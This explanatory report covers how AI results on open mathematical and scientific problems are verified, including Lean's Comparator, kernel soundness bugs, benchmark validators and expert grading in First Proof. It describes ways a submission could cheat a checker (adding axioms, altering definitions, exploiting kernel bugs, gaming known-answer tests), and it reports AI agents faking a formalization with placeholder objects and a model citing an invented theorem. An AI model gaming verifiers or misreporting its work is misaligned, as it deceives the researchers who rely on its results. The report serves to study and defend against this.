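*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) is a benchmark built entirely from records. Each of its ten problems concerns a quantity that depends on a whole number n and has no known general formula. One is the length of the shortest Golomb ruler with n marks, a ruler on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. The shortest with four marks has length 6, and its marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6 measure every distance from 1 to 6 exactly once. For 28 marks, the benchmark's records are a lower bound of 536 and an upper bound of 585. A 28-mark Golomb ruler of length 585 is enough to establish the upper bound, but the lower bound requires a proof that no such ruler is shorter than 536. Each new record therefore needs a proof in Lean that it is correct, no worse than the old record for any n, and better for at least one.

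When an agent beats a record in SqueezeBench, its result becomes the new record to beat. Manrique and colleagues deliberately set the 20 starting records below the best published bounds. Agents running Claude Opus 5, with up to an hour per record, beat every record at least once and had 82 improvements accepted in total. Agents running newer Claude models then started from those results and improved 19 of the 20 again. The first group's 82 improvements never went beyond the literature, so they show AI catching up with known mathematics. To count as a discovery, a result would have to beat the best published bound.

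### Brute force and rejected answers

Verifying that an object is correct does not show whether it came from a new idea or from a great deal of computing. When Epoch AI launched its collection, it warned that an AI system might propose an efficient search and a company might then run it on a supercomputer for a month. Epoch AI chose problems that brute force seemed unlikely to solve, but few of them had been tried with industrial-scale computing. The order-668 matrix is hard to classify for this reason. Nechita guesses that it took a mixture of new ideas, a strong model and a lot of computing, but the proportions cannot be determined from the matrix itself.

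In SqueezeBench, a brute-force program that tries every possible ruler would count as a correct bound because it computes the exact answer, and no later bound could beat it. But it would take far too long to be useful for large n. The benchmark therefore requires each new record to produce its value for every n up to 100 within a fixed amount of computing. A person then reads the submission to check that it doesn't switch to exhaustive search for n above 100.

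Verifiers can also reject correct answers. One problem in Epoch AI's collection asked for a surface with many singularities, points where it is not smooth. In June 2026 Epoch AI disclosed that its verifier could not yet handle one approach, labelled Method C, and changed the instructions to the models. A month later it withdrew the problem. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on variants of the open problems with known solutions and has people and AI models review their code. These checks can catch ordinary bugs, but a new solution may take a form that none of the known solutions had.

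### The knot problem that failed

The unknotting problem, which Epoch AI withdrew at the same time, had a verifier that could have accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. A knot in mathematics is a closed loop of string, and a diagram of it shows which strand passes over the other at each crossing. A crossing change switches which strand is on top. The unknotting number is the smallest number of crossing changes, across all possible diagrams of the knot, that turns it into a plain loop. The task was to find an algorithm that decides whether this number is one.

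To prove that a knot has unknotting number one, it is enough to show that it is not already a plain loop and to find one diagram in which a single change undoes it. A search that finds no such diagram doesn't settle the question, because a more complicated one may still exist. Epoch AI's *Find an algorithm to determine if a knot has unknotting number one* explains that there is no obvious limit on how complicated the diagram may need to be. To rule out the number one, mathematicians instead compute invariants, quantities that stay the same however the knot is drawn. Some of these show that a knot needs at least two changes.

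According to Epoch AI's *Deciding Unknotting Number One*, the verifier tested a proposed algorithm on a hidden set of 300 diagrams, with up to 100 crossings each, of knots whose unknotting numbers were known to be 0, 1 or 2. The algorithm had to classify all 300 correctly within an hour, or 12 seconds per diagram on average. This was not a complete check, which would have had to cover infinitely many knots.

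Using known answers made a shortcut possible. The organisers could be sure that a knot had unknotting number 2 only if an existing argument ruled out 1. A submission could have collected those arguments, used existing software to recognise plain loops, and answered "one" for every remaining knot. If it ran fast enough, it could have scored 300 out of 300 without a general method. Epoch AI had foreseen that a system might pass by combining ad hoc techniques, and planned to respond with harder examples.

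The time limit created the opposite risk. An algorithm that was provably correct but needed a century for each knot would have answered the mathematical question and failed the test. Epoch AI did not say which kind of error led it to withdraw the problem.

### Answers that no verifier can accept

There may also be no algorithm for the unknotting problem. In that case the right answer would be a proof that none can exist, which the verifier had no way to accept. Every verifier that tests objects has this limitation. A program can confirm a Hadamard matrix of order 668, but rejecting candidates one at a time cannot in practice show that none exists at order 2,396, the smallest order still open according to Egan and colleagues. Likewise, a single map refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, but if the conjecture is true in two, testing maps will never prove it.

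Other objects may exist but be too large to check. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that 10 to 40% of the collection is unsolvable for either reason, which is 5 to 20 of the 50 problems. If 20 are unsolvable, the most any system could solve is 30.

If somebody proves that an object does not exist, Epoch AI relies on mathematicians to judge the proof. Once they accept it, Epoch AI marks the problem as solved by AI if the proof came mainly from AI, and removes the problem if the proof came mainly from people. The great majority of open problems need a proof because, as Adamczewski and Bloom observe, they ask whether a general statement is true, and no single object would settle them.

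## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

Unlike a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a proof in Lean leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The formal statement may still differ from the question mathematicians asked, and such mismatches are much more common than errors in the checking.

### From statement to proof

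Programming languages give each piece of data a type, such as "number" or "text". Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, called a proof term. To check a proof, Lean works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

The theorem below is adapted from an example Henrik Böving posted on Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's forum. It is the basic rule of logic that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true.

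```
theorem modus_ponens
    (P Q : Prop)
    (hp : P)
    (hpq : P → Q) :
    Q :=
  hpq hp
```

The first line names the theorem, and the next introduces P and Q as propositions, which may be true or false. The line (hp : P) assumes a proof of P and calls it hp. The line after it assumes a proof that P implies Q and calls it hpq. In Lean, such a proof is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The conclusion, Q, comes next, and the symbol := marks the start of the proof. The last line is the proof, which applies hpq to hp. The result has type Q, as the conclusion requires, so Lean accepts it. If the last line were hp, its type would be P and Lean would reject it.

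In a test on an open problem, the system receives a statement written in Lean with the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean compiles the file with a warning, and the system must replace "sorry" with a real proof.

Proof terms for research mathematics are usually too long to write by hand. People and AI systems instead write tactics, which are commands such as simplifying an expression or arguing by induction, and Lean runs the tactics to build the term. They also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Tactics are complicated programs and can go wrong, so a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished term. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) describe a bug that made one automated tactic produce an invalid proof, which the kernel rejected.

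### What still has to be trusted

Lean has three standard axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another lets equivalent objects count as equal, as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. The third is the axiom of choice, a common assumption in modern mathematics.

A Lean file can also declare new axioms, which need no proof. A system could declare the conjecture itself as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Someone might also, in good faith, add a published theorem as an axiom because proving it in Lean would take too long, but Jason Rute argued on Lean Zulip (2025) that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. FrontierMath Erdős permits only Lean's three standard axioms.

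The benchmark enforces this rule with Comparator, a checker from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. Lean's *Comparator* explains how the tool handles submissions from people who may be trying to cheat. The examiner supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and the submitter supplies one with the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles both in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer. It then compares the statements, checks for forbidden axioms and runs the submission through the kernel.

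Adamczewski and Bloom list the kinds of cheating this prevents. A submission might prove a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, so Comparator requires the two statements to be identical. A submission might also keep the statement but change a definition it depends on. If "prime" meant any positive whole number, for example, Goldbach's conjecture would be trivial, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another whole number. Comparator therefore compares the definitions as well. A submission might also contain code that, during compilation, keeps part of the proof from reaching the kernel. Comparator ignores the results of that compilation and has the kernel check the whole proof.

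Comparator cannot fully check a solution when the problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. Its documentation gives the example of a challenge to settle the Riemann hypothesis by supplying a proposition and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a system could supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is obviously equivalent to itself, so a person has to check the answer.

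Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty with the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark contains three conjectures, one for each number.

### Bugs in the checkers

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Several were found in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026, some with the help of AI. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1, dated July 22, 2026, credit Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

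A more serious bug appeared three days later, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the developers' account of the bug. While processing one kind of nested definition, the kernel dropped any parameter that the definition did not use, and so never checked it. An invalid expression used as that parameter could lead to a proof of False, from which any statement follows. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but a program can send a definition to the kernel directly. Kiran Gopinathan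 reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. The developers had a fix an hour later.

This bug could fool Comparator too, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). Comparator can optionally run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of it by exploiting an unrelated fault that a newer version had already fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda fault.

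Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, fixed another bug that could get past Comparator when it ran only the official kernel. Lean's September release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) report three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text string. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem.

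The main defence against kernel bugs is to run several independent kernels. A Lean presentation from June 2026 lists at least three besides the official one and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records one such case, a proof of False that nanoda rejects but official versions as recent as 4.33.0 accepted. Kernels that share code can share bugs. The lean4lean kernel also had the Collatz bug because it handled these definitions with code ported from the official kernel.

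These bugs are a reason to use more than one up-to-date checker, but only a weak reason to doubt a result that experts have studied. A proof that exploits a bug has no mathematical argument behind it, and an expert trying to follow it would probably notice. Bloom has written informal explanations of all the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures that Astra settled.

### When Lean checks the wrong statement

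A valid proof can still settle the wrong question if the problem was formalized incorrectly. This nearly happened with Erdős problem #124 in late 2025. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, to prove the version of the problem in Google DeepMind's library. *Formal Conjectures* reports that this version contained an unintended extra hypothesis.

An extra hypothesis can make a theorem easier to prove, because the proof can use it. Suppose mathematicians want to know whether every whole number has some property, and the Lean version mistakenly includes the assumption that the number is odd. The kernel will accept a valid proof whether or not it uses this assumption, but a proof that uses it leaves the even numbers unsettled. If the proof never uses it, the assumption can be deleted and the same argument covers every number. Aristotle's proof of #124 did not use the extra hypothesis,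 so it also proved the statement without it.

Sometimes the error is in the source. Problem #728 concerns factorials, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. As originally written, it asked whether, for positive numbers ε and C, one can find whole numbers a, b and n such that

a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!,

with a and b both larger than εn, and a + b larger than n + C log n.

This is trivial for any ε below 1. If a and b both equal n, the two products are identical, and a + b = 2n is larger than n + C log n once n is large enough. The corrected version considers only small ε and requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ can be any number larger than C. This upper bound rules out the trivial solution for large n.

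The library's maintainers have corrected 291 errors. Only 16 came from the source, and another 23 came from conventions the source left unstated, such as when a question was meant to apply only to sufficiently large numbers. The other 252 arose in translation into Lean. In 140 of those, the Lean version misrepresented the text, for example by omitting a hypothesis or confusing "for every" with "there exists".

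In 103 cases the translator had overlooked how Lean represents mathematical objects. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Another example is a definition that was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial could satisfy the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been true simply because there were none.

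The maintainers also audited a frozen set of 100 statements and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. This gives some idea of the error rate, which the number of corrections does not. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems and at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, an error that could give a system undeserved credit. However, the set contained no open conjectures, and about a third of the statements were simple tests. The error rate for open conjectures may be higher, because it is notoriously hard to formalize a statement correctly without an accompanying proof.

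The library's simpler statements help catch some errors, because if an easy special case of a conjecture is false, a definition is probably wrong. The maintainers also use language models to compare the Lean version with the source, and they inspect any proof of an open conjecture by hand. They add corrections to the current library and the next version of the benchmark, but they never change released benchmark versions, so that older scores stay reproducible. Some corrections also reach the original source. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős problem #978 showed that it needed several extra conditions, which its wording now includes.

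Having the formal statement before anyone has a solution helps, because nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. The library already contained the Jacobian conjecture when Alpöge announced the counterexample, and a Lean proof confirmed the result against that earlier statement. OpenAI also used the library's statement for its Navier–Stokes proof, with only technical changes. FrontierMath Erdős takes 50 of its 68 conjectures from the library. Adamczewski and Bloom had AI formalize the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original problem.

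### The cost of translating a proof

Autoformalization means using AI to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. Translating a whole proof is much more work than translating a statement. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this in *LeanMarathon* with two recent papers on Erdős problems. Their system divides the work among several AI agents, all running GPT-5.5. One agent drafts a plan of small lemmas, each with "sorry" in place of a proof. Another compares the plan's main theorems with statements the researchers supplied. Other agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, and a repair agent rewrites parts of the plan that turn out to be wrong.

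The system formalized all seven target theorems in three runs. The times below are for the longest chain of steps that had to happen one after another.

| Run | Lean lines | Lemmas and theorems | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem #1051 and its generalisations | 8,513 | 111 | 12 hours | $257 |
| Problem #1196 | 3,988 | 44 | 12 hours | $189 |
| Problems #164 and #1217, built on the #1196 file | 14,592 | 147 | 41 hours | $624 |

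The proof of #1217 takes about 62 lines in the paper and became roughly 84 separate pieces in Lean. One step that the paper describes as a routine calculation needed about 14 lemmas. Where the paper says only that an induction gives the result, the agents had to build a 22-part construction.

The $300 budget in FrontierMath Erdős is tight compared with these costs. Zhang and colleagues' agents started with a finished proof, and the cheapest run still cost $189. The comparison is rough because the problems and models differ, but it supports Adamczewski and Bloom's warning that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

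Translation can also uncover mistakes. The paper on #1051 applied a lower bound at a point where its own conditions allowed the bound to fail. One agent noticed the gap and another repaired it. The agents also caught a misformalization in #1196. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge, so the first version of the theorem put an upper bound on a sum without requiring it to converge.

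The system failed on OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, an Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The disproof depends on advanced number theory that Mathlib almost entirely lacks. The agents replaced a number field, one of the central objects in the argument, with a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed the system's automatic checks, but it proved nothing about actual number fields. Later steps needed the actual objects, so the run stalled before reaching the main theorem.

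### Why Epoch AI both uses and avoids Lean

Epoch AI decided against using Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems, partly because it wanted to include problems that are hard to express in Lean. It also wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from the ability to formalize, and nobody can predict how much work it will take to formalize a solution that does not exist yet. Finally, it worried that Lean, which is still maturing, may have obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that the worry was reasonable.

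Lean had greater advantages for FrontierMath Erdős. Most of Erdős's conjectures are general statements, which custom verifiers cannot settle. Lean also replaces dozens of separate verifiers with one kernel that many people test. That kernel has had bugs, but so have Epoch AI's own verifiers, and fixing a kernel bug improves every benchmark that uses Lean.

The better choice depends on the problem. Lean would add little to a check as simple as the one for a Hadamard matrix. For a general conjecture, the practical alternative to Lean is to have people or AI models read the proof. Requiring Lean still excludes problems that its library cannot express, and a prove-or-disprove format gives no credit for some valuable results. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem such as Collatz. Mathematicians would often accept such a proof as the final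 result on the conjecture, but the pair's benchmark would count it as a failure.

### What the check leaves out

The kernel accepts a valid proof of a trivial exercise just as it accepts one of a famous conjecture, so the importance of a result depends on who chose the problem and why. A new proof may also contain few new ideas, and the kernel cannot identify them. Adamczewski and Bloom leave that task to human experts, who may need a long time.

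A checked proof can also be hard to learn from. Astra's disproof of Erdős problem #74 concerns colouring the points of infinite networks so that linked points have different colours. In these networks, any piece with n points needs only two colours after removing at most f(n) links, where f grows without limit, perhaps very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grew. Astra proved that for some f, three colours are always enough.

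The Lean theorem proves only that such an f exists. Adamczewski and Bloom read the argument and found that it appears to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n, which is more informative than the statement Lean checked. They regard Bloom's explanations of Astra's proofs as placeholders until experts can write full papers.

A Lean file also doesn't show who had the idea. The method behind the proof of #1196 grew out of a suggestion in GPT-5.4 Pro's output, which a group of mathematicians developed in a paper. Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math Inc., formalized the proof in roughly 4,000 lines, and Zhang and colleagues' system produced its own version of almost the same length. The kernel would check either version the same way whether the idea had come from a person or a model.

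## How are answers graded when no program can check them?

Mathematicians and scientists write most of their answers in prose. Unless somebody translates an answer into Lean, a reader has to judge it. AI models can read thousands of answers cheaply but accept many wrong ones. Human experts make fewer mistakes, but are scarce and slow.

### Screening by AI models

The 500 questions in UQ come from so many subjects that no single program could check the answers. Nie and colleagues therefore have AI models, which they call validators, screen answers before people look at them. Validators are meant to reject wrong answers, but an answer that passes may still be wrong.

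Screening makes sense only if judging is easier than answering. Judging may be easier because a judge can reject a long argument after finding one mistake, while its author has to get every step right. To test this, Nie and colleagues took 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Several models answered the questions and then judged one another's answers without seeing the answer key. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its judgements were right. As models got stronger, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering.

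The 65% is less impressive than it sounds. The published scores imply that only about 65 of the 500 answers used to compare validators were right, so a validator that rejected everything would have been correct about 87% of the time. Precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the validator accepts) are more useful measures.

Nie and colleagues improved precision by combining several checks. The validator first infers from the answer what question it was meant to address and compares that with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. In the standard version, the model makes each check three times, and a single rejection rules out the answer.

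| Validator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked whether the answer is correct | 13% | 91% |
| o3, simply asked whether the answer is correct | 21% | 78% |
| o3, stacked checks, three times each | 31% | 34% |
| o3, stacked checks, five times each | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stacked checks, both must accept | 40% | 25% |

With the simple question, Claude did no better than picking answers at random. The two-model version tripled precision, but it accepted 24 wrong answers along with 16 right ones and rejected the other 49 right ones. More rounds of checking did not reliably help, since five rounds gave worse precision and recall than three.

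The models were also biased graders. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated every model's. Using o3 to run the checks in combination removed most of this bias. Even so, when the researchers ranked five models with six validators, four of the five came first at least once. UQ therefore ranks models only by answers people have confirmed.

### What people found in the screened answers

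Answers from o3-pro, the best model in the paper, passed the validator on 75 of the 500 real UQ questions (15%). People checked 46 of those answers and confirmed four. Across all the models, at least one answer passed on 144 questions. Reviewers, including some of the people who had asked the questions, checked 91 of these and found correct answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited works that do not exist, which the validator missed because it ran on models that were not built to search the web.

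Only 11% of the checked questions had a right answer, well below the precision of the stacked checks on exam questions. Part of the difference may come from which answers people could check, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right. Harder questions would also lower precision, because fewer of the answers are good. If a validator accepts one bad answer in twenty, and only one answer in a hundred is good, most of what it accepts will be bad.

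GPT-5 has since passed screening on 88 questions, or 17.6%, more than any other model. But in June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* listed no confirmed answers from GPT-5, and the total for all models was ten, the same as in September 2025. The pass rate cannot show whether GPT-5 gives better answers than o3-pro or only more convincing ones.

Proofs written in prose are also hard to grade automatically. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) called the lack of a reliable automatic grader a critical gap, and collected expert ratings of proofs for 145 competition problems to test such graders. For research mathematics, organisers still rely on experts, sometimes after a model has ruled out some of the answers. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Feng and colleagues did this with 700 Erdős problems.

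### First Proof

The most thorough attempt at expert grading is First Proof, which ran three batches of ten solved but unpublished problems in 2026. In February the organisers posted the first batch online and gave everyone a week to solve it. There was no formal grading, only a message board for discussing the solutions. AI systems collectively solved at least six problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems its staff had picked the best of a few attempts.

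For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, following a procedure described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages and agreed not to work for AI companies for several months. They also tried each candidate problem on leading models, with a 30-minute limit, through a service that did not retain the data. The models solved none of the ten problems chosen, so the set is harder than a random sample of short research problems would be.

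Each system was either a public model or a harness that called public models. The organisers gave each system all ten problems at once, a fresh cloud computer and 24 hours, with no further human input. They replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent the solutions to 30 specialists, who met at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees read each solution, and an editorial board turned their reports into one verdict. Nature called this the first formally graded test of AI on research-level problems that were absent from the training data.

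The third batch, in October, followed a similar plan, with proofs of up to 12 pages and thirty reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, including one built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| Batch | System | Main AI models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich, Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
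| Second | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| Second | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| Third | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra on its own | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Third | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Third | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Third | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

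ProofCouncil's first score could arguably be seven. Errors in OpenAI's service kept ProofCouncil from submitting anything on Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved on its own. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the score as "six or seven". Technical faults also disrupted Momus.

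A harness can outperform the model inside it, but the improvement is expensive and far from certain. In the third batch, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, but it cost $1,888 and Astra cost $36. In the second batch, the UCLA harness cost $4,799 and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which cost $117. MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra on its own. Humanize cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

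The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. The contributors of Problem 6 in the second batch had worked on it and a related conjecture for four or five months, but two systems produced essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time on Problem 4 for about two weeks, but no system solved it.

### What counts as correct

In the second batch, referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. An error was minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix.

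A different grading policy could change the results. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two policies that treat the same gap differently. Under one, based on mathematical olympiads, a missing step is a substantial error if filling it takes a nontrivial argument. Under the other, meant for expert-level proofs, the gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent way to prove it, and the grader has found no reason why that approach fails. In First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had a workable strategy for Problem 10 but did not prove its central lemmas. The solution failed because all three referees asked for major revisions, but it might have passed under the more lenient policy.

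Some questions have no single complete answer to compare with. In Problem 3, a total of 1 is split into any number of weights, and each weight counts with probability p, independently of the others. The weights that count therefore add up to p on average. The question was for which values of p their sum is at least p with probability at least p, however the weights are chosen. This fails for p = 0.6, for example, because two weights of 1/2 add up to at least 0.6 only if both count, which has probability 0.36.

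The contributors could prove that the inequality holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that it holds up to 1/3, but thought that proving this might be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil did not find their argument, but it ruled out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The 2/k result appears to be new. All three referees passed ProofCouncil's answer, although it was partial and differed from the contributors' own. Momus also proved the 1/k case, but wrongly conjectured that no other p above 0 works, and its answer failed.

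The grading rules put correctness first. On Problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted parts of a published paper almost line by line, reusing its labels, and did not cite it. The paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. The organisers say that a journal would probably have rejected a paper that did this immediately, but under their rules a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below "minor revisions".

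In the third batch, referees scored correctness, exposition and citation separately. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition. A count of solved problems therefore includes proofs that mathematicians would not publish without revision.

### Marks below zero

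A system that always submits something makes referees read many wrong proofs, so the third batch introduced negative marks. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a blank earned 0, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. If right answers always earned 1 and wrong ones −1, submitting would raise a system's expected total only if its answer was more likely right than wrong.

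Siege left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. But wrong answers don't lower the headline result, which is the number of problems solved, so a developer who cares mainly about that number still has an incentive to guess. The systems also had unequal access to information. GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, which would not have turned up the unpublished solutions but could have turned up related work.

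### Disagreements and hidden errors

Referees sometimes disagreed. On Problem 8 in the second batch, they debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or should be rejected, because it relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature, though they thought the fact was probably true. One referee of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 10 also hesitated between those two ratings. The editorial board settled such cases, and none of the disagreements it described was about whether a solution should pass. In OpenProblemBench, however, the AI judges disagreed about how many problems had been solved.

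A greater danger is an error that no referee notices. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI solutions tended to work through routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the required result from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the problem itself. All three referees caught the error.

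ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's mistake on Problem 5 was subtler. The problem was to determine whether a system driven by random noise can have more than one equilibrium. The proof needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the cited theorem guarantees it only from almost every starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. According to the organisers, a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

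First Proof guards against such errors by giving each solution to at least two specialists, and it publishes the solutions and referee reports so that others can look for mistakes. Grading is also easier than it would be for an open problem, because a human proof already exists. Momus, for example, tried to prove that the answer to Problem 1 was no, but the contributors had already proved that it was yes. Without a known answer, a referee would have had to find the faulty step before rejecting the solution.

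### Work that has to be done again

Human graders must read another set of proofs for every new system, whereas a verifier, once written, can check another system with almost no extra work. In the second batch, only four systems produced 39 solutions, which received at least 78 referee reports. Some reports took a lot of thought. For example, the referees of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 spent much of their time looking for ways to fill its gap.

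First Proof gives its referees modest research funding from donations by AI companies and foundations. Negative marks may also reduce the referees' work, since Siege left five answers blank, which spared them at least ten reports. But the organisers cannot reconvene thirty experts whenever a developer releases a new model, and they publish the solutions after each batch, so later systems can look them up.

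Developers who miss a First Proof batch have to grade their systems some other way. The team behind a harness called Ansatz ran it on the third batch without internet access, then had a second language model compare its results with the published answers. The team acknowledges that this comparison did not review the proofs. A system could get full credit for reaching the right conclusion by a bad argument, so Ansatz's score is not comparable with the referees' scores. First Proof plans a fourth batch for January 2027, with new problems and separate tests for open-weight and frontier systems.

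## How are AI answers to open scientific questions verified?

A referee can judge a mathematical proof from the text alone, but scientists have to run experiments to test a claim that a drug treats a disease. Each experiment only makes the claim more or less likely.

### What a positive result is worth

How much an experiment reveals depends on how likely a positive result is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. A positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by the first probability divided by the second.

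Suppose that one in 100 candidate drugs would help patients, and that 90% of the helpful drugs work on cells in a dish, but so do 30% of the useless ones. A positive result then triples the odds that a drug helps, from 1:99 to 3:99, which is still only about a 3% chance. By contrast, a correct program for checking Hadamard matrices never accepts an incorrect matrix, so a single pass is enough to show that a matrix is valid.

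*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checks are nearly free, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, costly and only partly informative.

Scientists make up for weak tests by combining several kinds of evidence. They state a prediction before they see the result, so they can't adjust the prediction to fit. They run controls, which are similar samples that get no treatment or one whose effect is known. Other laboratories repeat the experiment, and someone searches the literature to check whether the result is new. To give an AI system credit for a good hypothesis, scientists also need to know how often a human expert or a simple rule would have done as well.

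### Leukaemia drugs in a dish

Nature published two of the best-documented laboratory tests of AI-generated hypotheses on May 19, 2026. One involved Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on Gemini that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

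Oncologists chose five drugs to test from the 30 that Co-Scientist ranked highest. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer. Experts chose three of these, and one, KIRA6, inhibited the cells.

The team tested the drug KIRA6 on four leukaemia cell lines and, as a control, on TK6, a line of non-cancerous blood cells. They measured KIRA6's IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, in three independent experiments. A lower IC50 means the cells are more sensitive to the drug.

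| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 nM |
| TK6 | Non-cancerous control | 180 nM |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 nM |

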